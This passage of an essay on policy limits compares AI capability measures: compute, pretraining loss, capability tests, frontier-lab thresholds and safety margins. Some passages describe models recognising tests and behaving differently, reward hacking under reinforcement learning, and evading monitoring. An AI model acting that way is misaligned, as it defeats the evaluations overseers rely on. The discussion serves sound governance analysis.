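| Penalty that works without the consent of those bound | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A landmark helps people agree on a limit, but a limit can hold without one. A blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 per cent is no more natural than a deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP, and it has worked much better. A landmark probably matters more where nobody can enforce the limit, as with the ban on poison gas.

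Clear measurement did not make the ceiling hold either. In 2003 everyone knew that France and Germany were over it. Governments could also tamper with the measure, and The Independent's *Fetish figure that threatens the single currency* describes how some used fudges to appear to meet the target before the euro. But a limit that nobody can check is worse, since the Syrian government could carry out small attacks and leave others arguing about what had happened.

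The fact that a limit is easy to keep at first is almost no evidence that it will hold. Neither the embryo limit nor the red line required any sacrifice when it was announced, but the embryo limit lasted for decades and the red line failed within about a year. The sacrifice a limit requires later is a better guide, because both failures came when it increased. Yet the embryo limit has restricted research since 2016, and scientists in Britain still obey it. A researcher there who wants a longer limit has to persuade Parliament to change it, and faces prosecution if she exceeds the current one first.

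The clearest difference is who decides whether to enforce the limit. Drivers, laboratories and power stations can't excuse themselves from their limits. But the governments bound by the deficit ceiling also decided together whether to punish a breach, and Obama could decide alone whether to keep his promise to act.

Five cases can't prove this, and they differ in another way. The limits that held are rules that states impose on people and companies, while the ones that failed are rules that states tried to impose on themselves or each other. States may be harder to bind. The Fukushima schoolyard case is consistent with this, since the Japanese government relaxed the public dose limit when it would have had to bear the cost of meeting it. Someone who proposes a limit on a government, or on anyone else who can rewrite the rules, should therefore worry more about who will enforce it than about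 finding the perfect number.

### When a limit ought to move

A limit can hold and still be wrong. The United States has kept its 50 mSv limit for nuclear workers even though estimates of the risk have risen sharply. A bad limit is more likely to last if it is a focal point, because people may support a conspicuous number without asking whether it is a good one.

Breaking a limit can also be the better policy. Cutting a deficit during a recession can deepen the recession, and The Independent calls some of the austerity before the euro "entirely inappropriate in the economic circumstances". But a government that breaks a bad limit whenever it sees fit will find it harder to persuade people that it will keep a good one. Supporters of stability are right that this trust is valuable, so moving a limit should require strong evidence, but trust can't justify keeping a limit that does more harm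 than the trust is worth.

A government can reduce the conflict by deciding in advance how the limit may change. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule need not prescribe the same action in every circumstance. A flood rule could prohibit relief entirely, or it could set different responses for different circumstances. An outsider should be able to check the conditions, and someone other than the beneficiary should decide whether they are met. The Maastricht Treaty allowed for recessions, but finance ministers still made the final decisions on one another's deficits.

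Before the change takes effect, the government should also decide how to judge its results. Volokh points out that opponents of a further step have the most power to insist on a fair evaluation while the first step is still under debate. If Britain's Parliament extended the embryo limit to 28 days, for example, it could say at the same time what independent reviewers should look for and when to report. It could also set a firm outer limit, since people may accept a modest change more readily if they trust that a larger one won't follow, although a later Parliament could repeal that limit.

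Some rule changes can be limited to future cases. Kydland and Prescott observe that once an invention exists, the public would gain if the government cancelled the patent, but inventors who expected this would invent less. A government that shortens patents only for later inventions keeps its promise to people who relied on the old rule. Exempting existing cases works less well for safety limits, because new evidence of danger may require everyone to stop immediately.

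A regulator may want a quick procedure for tightening a limit and a slower one for loosening it. But over time this could make the limit stricter than anyone would now choose, since each alarm would tighten it and few people would have the patience to reverse the change. One remedy is to let emergency restrictions expire after a fixed period unless the regulator renews them with fresh evidence.

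## Choosing what to measure in an AI system

A regulator who wants to limit an AI system has no ready-made measurement like the count of days in a laboratory's records or a driver's breath test. The main candidates are the amount of computation that went into the system, how well it predicts text, and how well it does on tests. Governments have written laws that use computation as the measure, but in late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about whether companies should set limits on text prediction instead.

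### Why AI has no breath test

AI ability, unlike blood alcohol, has no agreed unit. A model may write excellent software but judge arguments poorly, so its overall score depends on which tasks the testers include.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *General capability*, an essay on why AI progress has no natural scale, compares this index to IQ. The spacing of IQ scores comes from the statistical method, so a rise from 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. Chess-style ratings have a more meaningful scale, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other, but they describe only who wins.

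There is also no record of AI disasters comparable to the roadside data linking blood alcohol to crashes, and regulators can't wait for one to accumulate. Any AI measure is therefore a proxy with an uncertain link to harm, and harm also depends on who uses the model and what safeguards it has.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. For most language models, it is roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

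6 × 200 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That is just above 10^25, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53 uses a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. Developers above it must publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. All three laws allow developers to cross these thresholds but impose duties on those that do.

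The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. An outsider can also estimate it, because large training runs need a lot of hardware. A run on 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations.

As methods improve, a given ability takes less compute, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed halved every year, for example, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 in a little over three years.

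This has already begun to happen. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) adds that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. On the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. In the same discussion, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worried that smaller computing centres may soon be enough to train a dangerous model, which would be a problem for international agreements that monitor only the biggest ones.

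Lowering the threshold tenfold would catch more of these models, but in the halving example it would keep the threshold effective for only about three more years. It would also impose duties on more developers whose models are harmless.

The stage of training matters too. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results. California's threshold counts the operations in both stages, but an operation in one may add far more ability than in the other. Developers can also let a finished model write out longer reasoning before it answers, which improves results without adding to training compute. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers were relying on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to these other methods. He also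 thought pretraining might be reaching its limits. Newer figures from OpenAI contradict that, but his objection to the laws doesn't depend on it.

A developer can easily stay below a compute threshold, for instance by training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains some of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation.

### Pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss would avoid part of this problem, because loss measures what the computation achieved. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and records the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

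loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50 per cent and another 25 per cent, the negative logarithms of those probabilities are 0.69 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.04. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so OpenAI's "log-perplexity" is the loss itself.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies use this number to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should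 be.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, though he acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position. The figures below come from summaries in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model assigned to the correct token.

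| Model or level | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% |

Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in what a model can do, but the loss does not indicate which abilities will appear at which level. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

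One clear advantage of loss over most tests is that models don't run out of room to improve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many tests became obsolete. Loss can also reveal a change in the pace of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, which leaves little time to negotiate a limit.

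### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but set out three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

His main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the results:

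| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores are 15.5 points apart. GPT-4.5 has both a lower loss and a lower score than o3, so a cap at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with almost identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss indicates a model's minimum capability but not its maximum.

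Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a regulator tracking only loss would have seen very little change. Yet according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before.

Kaplan also thinks a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Suppose a developer adjusted a model so that every correct token lost a tenth of its probability to nonsense tokens. The loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model at 0.76 would then score 0.865, close to GPT-4.5, although its best guess for each word would usually be the same as before. Ivanov gives a more extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on any text that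 contains one, but it could be extremely capable.

Finally, if a cap on loss stopped companies from improving pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks rather than for predicting text, as pretraining does, and a flawed scoring system can reward cheating. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of these tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

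This is the bunching problem in a new form, since companies would stay within the limit by expanding an activity it doesn't cover. Ivanov used 19 openly released reasoning models to estimate how much progress companies could still make. At a fixed loss, scores on the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall, a ratio of 52 per cent (margin of error 35 to 75). If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace.

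Halving the pace could still be worthwhile, so this doesn't rule out Pachocki's proposal, and Pachocki also mentions "other measurements". But the estimate comes from a period when nobody had capped loss. If a cap stopped companies from improving their models through pretraining, they might find faster ways to improve them by other means. Kaplan's evidence is strong against a limit on loss alone, but weaker against including loss in a set of measures.

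### Why each company's scale is private

A loss of 0.80 at OpenAI is not comparable to a loss of 0.80 at Anthropic, because each company tests its models on its own unpublished code. A blood-alcohol limit avoids this problem, since a reading of 0.05 means the same in Utah and Scotland.

Companies have a good reason to keep the test text secret. A published test would soon end up in everyone's training data, and models could then predict the text from memory. Competitors' models are unlikely to have seen a company's internal code. But nobody outside the company can rerun the test or tell whether one company's code is easier to predict than another's. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their average losses per token would not be comparable even on the same text.

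Some of these problems can be fixed. Ivanov adjusted his figures to remove the effect of different tokens, and got similar results on code, web pages and other text. That partly answers the philosopher Toby Ord's criticism that newer models might do well on OpenAI's test because developers now train them on more code. An independent body could keep a secret text and test every company's models on it, but it would need access to each model as it was before reinforcement learning, and companies seldom release that version. For now, outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights, so companies could not yet adopt one common number.

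### Capability tests

Tests of what a finished model can do come closer to measuring what regulators care about. A tester might ask the model to break into a practice computer network, or compare how well novices do a laboratory task with and without its help. METR tests models on a set of tasks and rates each task by how long people took to complete it. By this measure, the length of task that leading models could complete had been doubling every four months.

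Any fixed set of tasks can saturate. If the longest task takes a person 16 hours and a model completes everything, the test can't show whether the model's limit is 20 hours or 200. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR has responded with much longer and more open-ended tasks. These take a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to estimate how long a person would need and judge whether the result is any good. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

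A test can also miss an ability that the model already has, which evaluators call under-elicitation. A model may fail because the tester gave it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools, or because its safety training made it refuse. So while success shows that a model has an ability, failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. A developer who benefits from a low score also has little reason to look hard for abilities. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a commentary on that model's release, argues that outside evaluators with shallow access may fail to find dangerous abilities that users later discover, since users have far more time and can try techniques that did not exist during the test. Google DeepMind, by contrast, let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters.

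The model itself may behave differently during a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. An AI model may recognise a test without anyone programming it to, because test scenarios often look tidier than real work. Developers have seen models write mid-task that the situation looks like a test. If a model then acts more cautiously or performs less well, the result is weak evidence of what it would do in ordinary use. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, but they can't easily be sure they have succeeded.

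### What the experts agreed on

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts which kinds of threshold they favoured. The team included researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford and the OECD. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 invited experts gave their views on 98 statements. The researchers also collected arguments through a public consultation, which was not a representative poll.

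Participants generally agreed that governments should have several types of threshold, each with its own purpose and measure. One might determine which models need closer examination, and another whether a company may release a model. Participants wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They thought neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and most also thought a company should publicly disclose when it crosses one.

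Some valued training compute as a metric because it is easy to measure and check, while others thought developers could game it or that it would soon become ineffective. But they widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a model's risk is unacceptable. They did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds or how many levels to have.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a bias in their survey. They did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have implied that they were, and some participants volunteered doubts. The answers also predate the public argument over pretraining loss. Still, experts who disagreed about compute agreed on what they wanted from a threshold, which is a reasonable basis for comparing the measures.

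### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Closeness to harm | Can outsiders check it? | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Weak, and weakening as efficiency improves | Fairly well, from chips, electricity and time | Moderate: large runs are hard to hide, but smaller ones can achieve more |
| Pretraining loss | Weak to moderate, because it omits later training | Poorly, while tests and early versions of models stay private | Weak: developers can worsen the score cheaply |
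| General capability index | Moderate | Well for released models, poorly for internal ones | Moderate for released models |
| Tests of specific dangerous abilities | Strongest | Only with deep access | Weak to moderate: developers may elicit too little, and models may recognise a test |

No measure of an AI system is best on every criterion. The easiest one to check is becoming a weaker indicator of harm, while the one most closely tied to harm is among the hardest to check. Blood alcohol does much better on both ease of checking and connection to harm, which is partly why a single numerical limit works for drivers.

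People usually worry that companies will inflate their scores on AI tests, but a limit on those scores would give companies a reason to keep them low. For a released model, the two pressures partly offset each other, because a company would struggle to advertise its model as the best available while reporting mediocre results to the regulator. Companies don't face this tension when the limit uses a measure that customers ignore, such as pretraining loss, or when they keep the model for internal use.

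The measures also become available at different times. A developer knows the planned compute before training, the loss during pretraining, and the results of most capability tests only when the model is nearly finished, so a regulator who wants to stop a company from creating a dangerous model can't rely entirely on tests of the finished one.

### Using several measures together

Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: general ability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Measuring general ability would remove much of the incentive to move effort into reinforcement learning, because gains would count whichever stage of training produced them.

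A regulator with several measures has to decide how to combine them. Suppose it has three measures whose errors are independent, and each misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. If the regulator flags every model that crosses at least one threshold, it misses only 0.8 per cent of dangerous models (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) but flags 27 per cent of harmless ones. If it flags only models that cross all three, it flags 0.1 per cent of harmless models but misses 49 per cent of dangerous ones.

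It makes sense to use the "any" rule for a trigger, since a false alarm only leads to an extra examination. For example, a trigger for models with a loss below 0.89 or an index score above 140 would have caught GPT-4.5 on loss, and o1 and o3 on their scores. A trigger that required both conditions would have caught none of them. For a red line, a false alarm means forbidding something harmless, so a regulator needs stronger evidence than one imperfect number. Loss, like compute, therefore works better as a first filter than as the basis for a ban.

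In practice the mistakes won't be independent. A model that recognises tests may do badly on both a general index and a test of dangerous abilities for the same reason, so adding more tests of the same kind helps less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. Compute and loss are useful here because they don't depend on how the finished model behaves.

Measures will sometimes conflict. OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a matching change. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models also differ in how well they use long written reasoning, which raises test scores without affecting loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, stresses that this is only a hypothesis. A regulator who watched both kinds of measure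 would have seen cause for alarm in one but not the other, with no agreed explanation. The rule should therefore state in advance what happens when measures conflict, or companies will argue for whichever number suits them.

Someone outside the company also has to see the numbers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Access for evaluators does not guarantee that readers can check the evidence, and in an earlier review they could not check most of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk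 and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

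## Setting an AI capability threshold and its safety margin

Once regulators have chosen what to measure, they have to decide how much of it is too much. The limit for drivers is a number, but the leading AI companies have so far described their limits for misuse in words, and most of their wording leaves room for argument.

The companies start from a possible disaster and ask what currently prevents it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind, staff identify the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. They then set each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need for that harm to occur. For example, if few people can make a biological weapon because few have the laboratory skill, the threshold belongs where a model can supply that skill. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a similar method and defines severe harm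 as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

### The wording of the thresholds

The table summarizes the misuse thresholds in these two frameworks and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The third column lists what an outsider with full access to the model could check. A "zero-day" is a flaw still unknown to the software's maker, and "uplift" is how much better someone does with the model than without it.

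| Threshold | Ability, in short | Checkable | Matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use them | The helpers' training, such as a science degree | "Significantly help", "serious potential" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need | The team's budget; comparison with 2023 AI | "Functionally substitute" |
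| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Novices' training; comparison with 2021 tools | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or completes production alone | Whether a person had to step in | "Highly dangerous" |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automates whole attacks, or the discovery and use of flaws | Whether a person had to step in | "Reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
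| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Finds and exploits zero-days alone, or plans and carries out novel attacks | Whether the attack works; whether the flaw was unknown | "Many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that adds expected harm | Little, because the framework doesn't describe its "reference scenarios" | "Severe scale" |
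| Google, cyber | Gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm | Almost nothing | "Sufficient", "high impact" |

Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyber misuse. Most other thresholds are triggers, which require safeguards but allow the company to release the model. OpenAI's Critical thresholds come closer to red lines, because the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

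The comparison with older tools matters because small increases add up. Suppose each new model raises a novice's chance of success by two percentage points. No release looks significant compared with the previous model, yet after ten releases the chance has risen by 20 points. A fixed baseline, such as "tools available in 2021", avoids this repeat of the sorites problem. Amazon's cyber threshold instead refers to help beyond "other publicly available research or tools", a baseline that rises whenever a competitor publishes something better.

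*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists Amazon's wording along with that of several other companies. It argues that company thresholds typically aren't based on specific threats, and that they should be quantitative so that people can tell when a model is getting close. The start-up Magic comes closest to a quantitative threshold. One of its criteria is a tenfold fall in what an expert attacker must spend to find new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also points out that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before it automates anything, which a threshold based on automation might miss.

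All of these thresholds are worded more like standards than bright lines, since somebody has to judge whether help was "meaningful". A fixed test score would be easier to apply, but Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024 because its most accurate tests changed too often. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low, and admits that companies may have very different ideas of what makes such an argument good.

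### Between shown and ruled out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which included stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model, without knowing whether the model needed them. Anthropic's policy at the time required these safeguards if a model had reached the relevant capability threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was well short of it. Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on the most important tests, so Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the safeguards.

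More testing did not resolve the difficulty. Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" over biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But answering questions about biology is different from helping a novice succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

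Cyber abilities can be easier to establish. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. It tightened security and paused any work on Astra that didn't meet the new controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was over the threshold (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

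Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. It might have seen the answers in training, so testers built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web code. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate work led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system. Testers can check whether such an attack works by running it, so they could answer a question in less than four weeks that might take biologists many months.

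OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra in the meantime. Its framework permits work to continue if the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are adequate.

The formula for closing the bridge shows why a developer might apply safeguards to a model in the middle zone without withdrawing it. Suppose needless safeguards cause a loss of 1 unit, releasing a dangerous model without them causes a loss of 19, and banning a harmless model causes a loss of 20. Safeguards are worthwhile once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1/20, or 5 per cent. If safeguards were not an option, a ban would be worthwhile only above 20/39, or about 51 per cent. A developer who puts the chance at 30 per cent should therefore apply the safeguards but could not justify a ban.

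A company can decide its own actions by this kind of precaution, but doing so doesn't persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince governments and competitors to act, but it found that saying "we aren't sure" made a weak case.

### Starting from an acceptable risk

A regulator could instead decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out what level of capability would produce it. Regulators of airliners, for example, generally want a catastrophic failure of any one system to be rarer than about once in a billion flying hours. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In those industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk by weighing it against the benefits, companies must show that their products meet it, and inspectors check. AI companies,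 by contrast, mainly govern themselves.

Nuclear engineers developed the method for checking such targets. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a possible disaster into smaller events, such as a pump failing and then a backup failing. Engineers could estimate the probability of each event and combine the estimates, even though the disaster had never happened.

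Here is how the calculation might go for AI, with invented figures. A government decides to accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that an AI model enables an attack that kills at least a thousand people. It expects 20 groups a year to try, and safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts to get the model's help. The expected number of attacks is

20 × 0.01 × s,

where s is the amount by which the model's help raises a group's chance of success. To keep this below 0.001, s must stay below 0.5 per cent. The capability threshold belongs at the point where a model's help reaches that level. If the safeguards stopped only 90 per cent of attempts, s would have to stay below 0.05 per cent, so a developer with weak safeguards would need a much lower threshold.

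The next step, finding out which models reach 0.5 per cent, is difficult. Even if every group of novices given a model failed, researchers would need to test about 600 groups to be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success was below 0.5 per cent. They would also have to use a harmless substitute for the weapon and argue that it was equally difficult to make.

The other inputs are no easier to estimate. Nobody knows how many groups will attempt an attack, and safeguards that stop 99 per cent of attempts this month may stop fewer once attackers have practised. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true risk could be anywhere from one attack in a million years to about one a year. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but the range would still be too wide to justify a precise limit.

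Jackson and colleagues give a deeper reason for caution. The nuclear method works when engineers can list in advance how a system might fail. But a general-purpose model is used in open-ended settings, for purposes its developer never considered, and its mistakes can be hard to spot. The 22 experts at the workshop behind their paper left many questions open, including how to get well-calibrated estimates from specialists and how to check a risk model against reality.

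They compare two proposals for doing better. One builds detailed scenarios and estimates the likelihood and harm of each. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on others. This dependence can greatly change the estimate. Suppose an attack has four steps, and attackers on average have a 50 per cent chance at each. Treating the steps as independent gives a 6 per cent chance of completing the attack. But suppose half the attackers are skilled and have a 90 per cent chance at every step, while the rest have 10 per cent. The average chance at the first step is still 50 per cent, but about 33 per cent of attacks succeed, because attackers who get through one step are likely to get through the next. An AI model that made everyone skilled would raise the figure to 66 per cent.

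A network also lets analysts update their estimate after a new test result or incident. Jackson and colleagues showed how they would break a threat into measurable parts, using the example of AI-assisted phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Phishing is a favourable case because it happens constantly and so produces plenty of data. For a biological attack, analysts would have very little data to correct a bad estimate.

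For now, the method is more useful for exposing assumptions than for producing a number. A developer that calls a risk acceptable would have to state how many attackers it expects and how often its safeguards fail, and critics could then dispute those figures.

### Calculating the margin

Even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if a developer discovers that a model has crossed it months after the event. The developer therefore needs to act at a lower level. One way to calculate the gap is

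margin = (capability growth per month × months between tests) + allowance for test error + allowance for better prompting or tools.

The first term covers changes in the model's capability before the next test. The second covers tests that underestimate capability by chance. The third covers users who get more out of the model than the testers did, for instance by connecting it to better software.

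Suppose the danger level is a score of 80 on a 100-point test. Scores rise by 4 points a month and the developer tests every three months. It allows 5 points for test error and 10 for better prompting and tools. The margin is (4 × 3) + 5 + 10 = 27 points, so the developer should have its safeguards ready at a score of 53. The table shows what happens when progress or the testing schedule changes.

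| Growth per month | Months between tests | Margin | Act at a score of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 53 |
| 8 | 3 | 39 | 41 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 27 | 53 |
| 4 | 6 | 39 | 41 |
| 8 | 6 | 63 | 17 |

If the pace of progress doubles, the margin rises from 27 points to 39, and testing twice as often brings it back to 27. At that faster pace, testing only every six months raises the margin to 63 points, and the developer would have to act on models that can do very little. These figures assume that safeguards are ready. If they take two months to build, the developer must add two months of growth to the margin, or 8 points at the original pace and 16 at the faster one. Faster progress may also raise the third allowance, because prompting and tools improve too.

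Real progress can be much faster than this. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and a newer OpenAI model scored 76 per cent in November, a rise of about 16 points a month. With tests every three months and the same allowances, the margin would be 63 points, so a developer with a danger level of 80 should have acted before GPT-5. Two results can't establish a trend, and a score can't keep rising at that rate for long. OpenAI still took a similar approach, saying it would plan as though each new model could reach its High level.

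Anthropic's experience shows how hard the terms are to estimate. Its first policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer and tests every three months. A review a year later found that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to establish the buffer, because they had no method that could predict it with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). The company dropped the fixed buffer and lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

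Testing less often can be worthwhile if the tests are better, but the case for it weakens as progress speeds up. In the example, going from three months to six between tests adds 12 points to the margin, so the better tests would have to cut the two allowances from a total of 15 points to 3 to keep the margin the same. If growth were one point a month, they would only have to cut the total to 12.

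Google sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its main thresholds to catch a model that might cross a main one before the next full assessment. The company says it may move the alert thresholds or test more often if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how large the buffer is or whether Google has adjusted it.

### Who bears the risk

A company that chooses an acceptable level of risk is also deciding how safe other people will be. The company earns money from its model and its customers get to use it, but the people who would die in an engineered epidemic may never have used it. Anthropic commits to explaining whether a model's benefits justify its risks, and its chief executive and another senior official normally make the final decision. Google writes of "balancing safety with innovation". If either company only added up gains and losses,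 it would not see whether the people in danger are the ones who benefit.

Radiation regulators allow workers higher doses than the public, partly because workers chose their jobs. By the same reasoning, a company might let informed employees or volunteers take risks that it may not impose on strangers. But this reasoning applies only when the danger stays with the people who accepted it, and an epidemic would spread to others.

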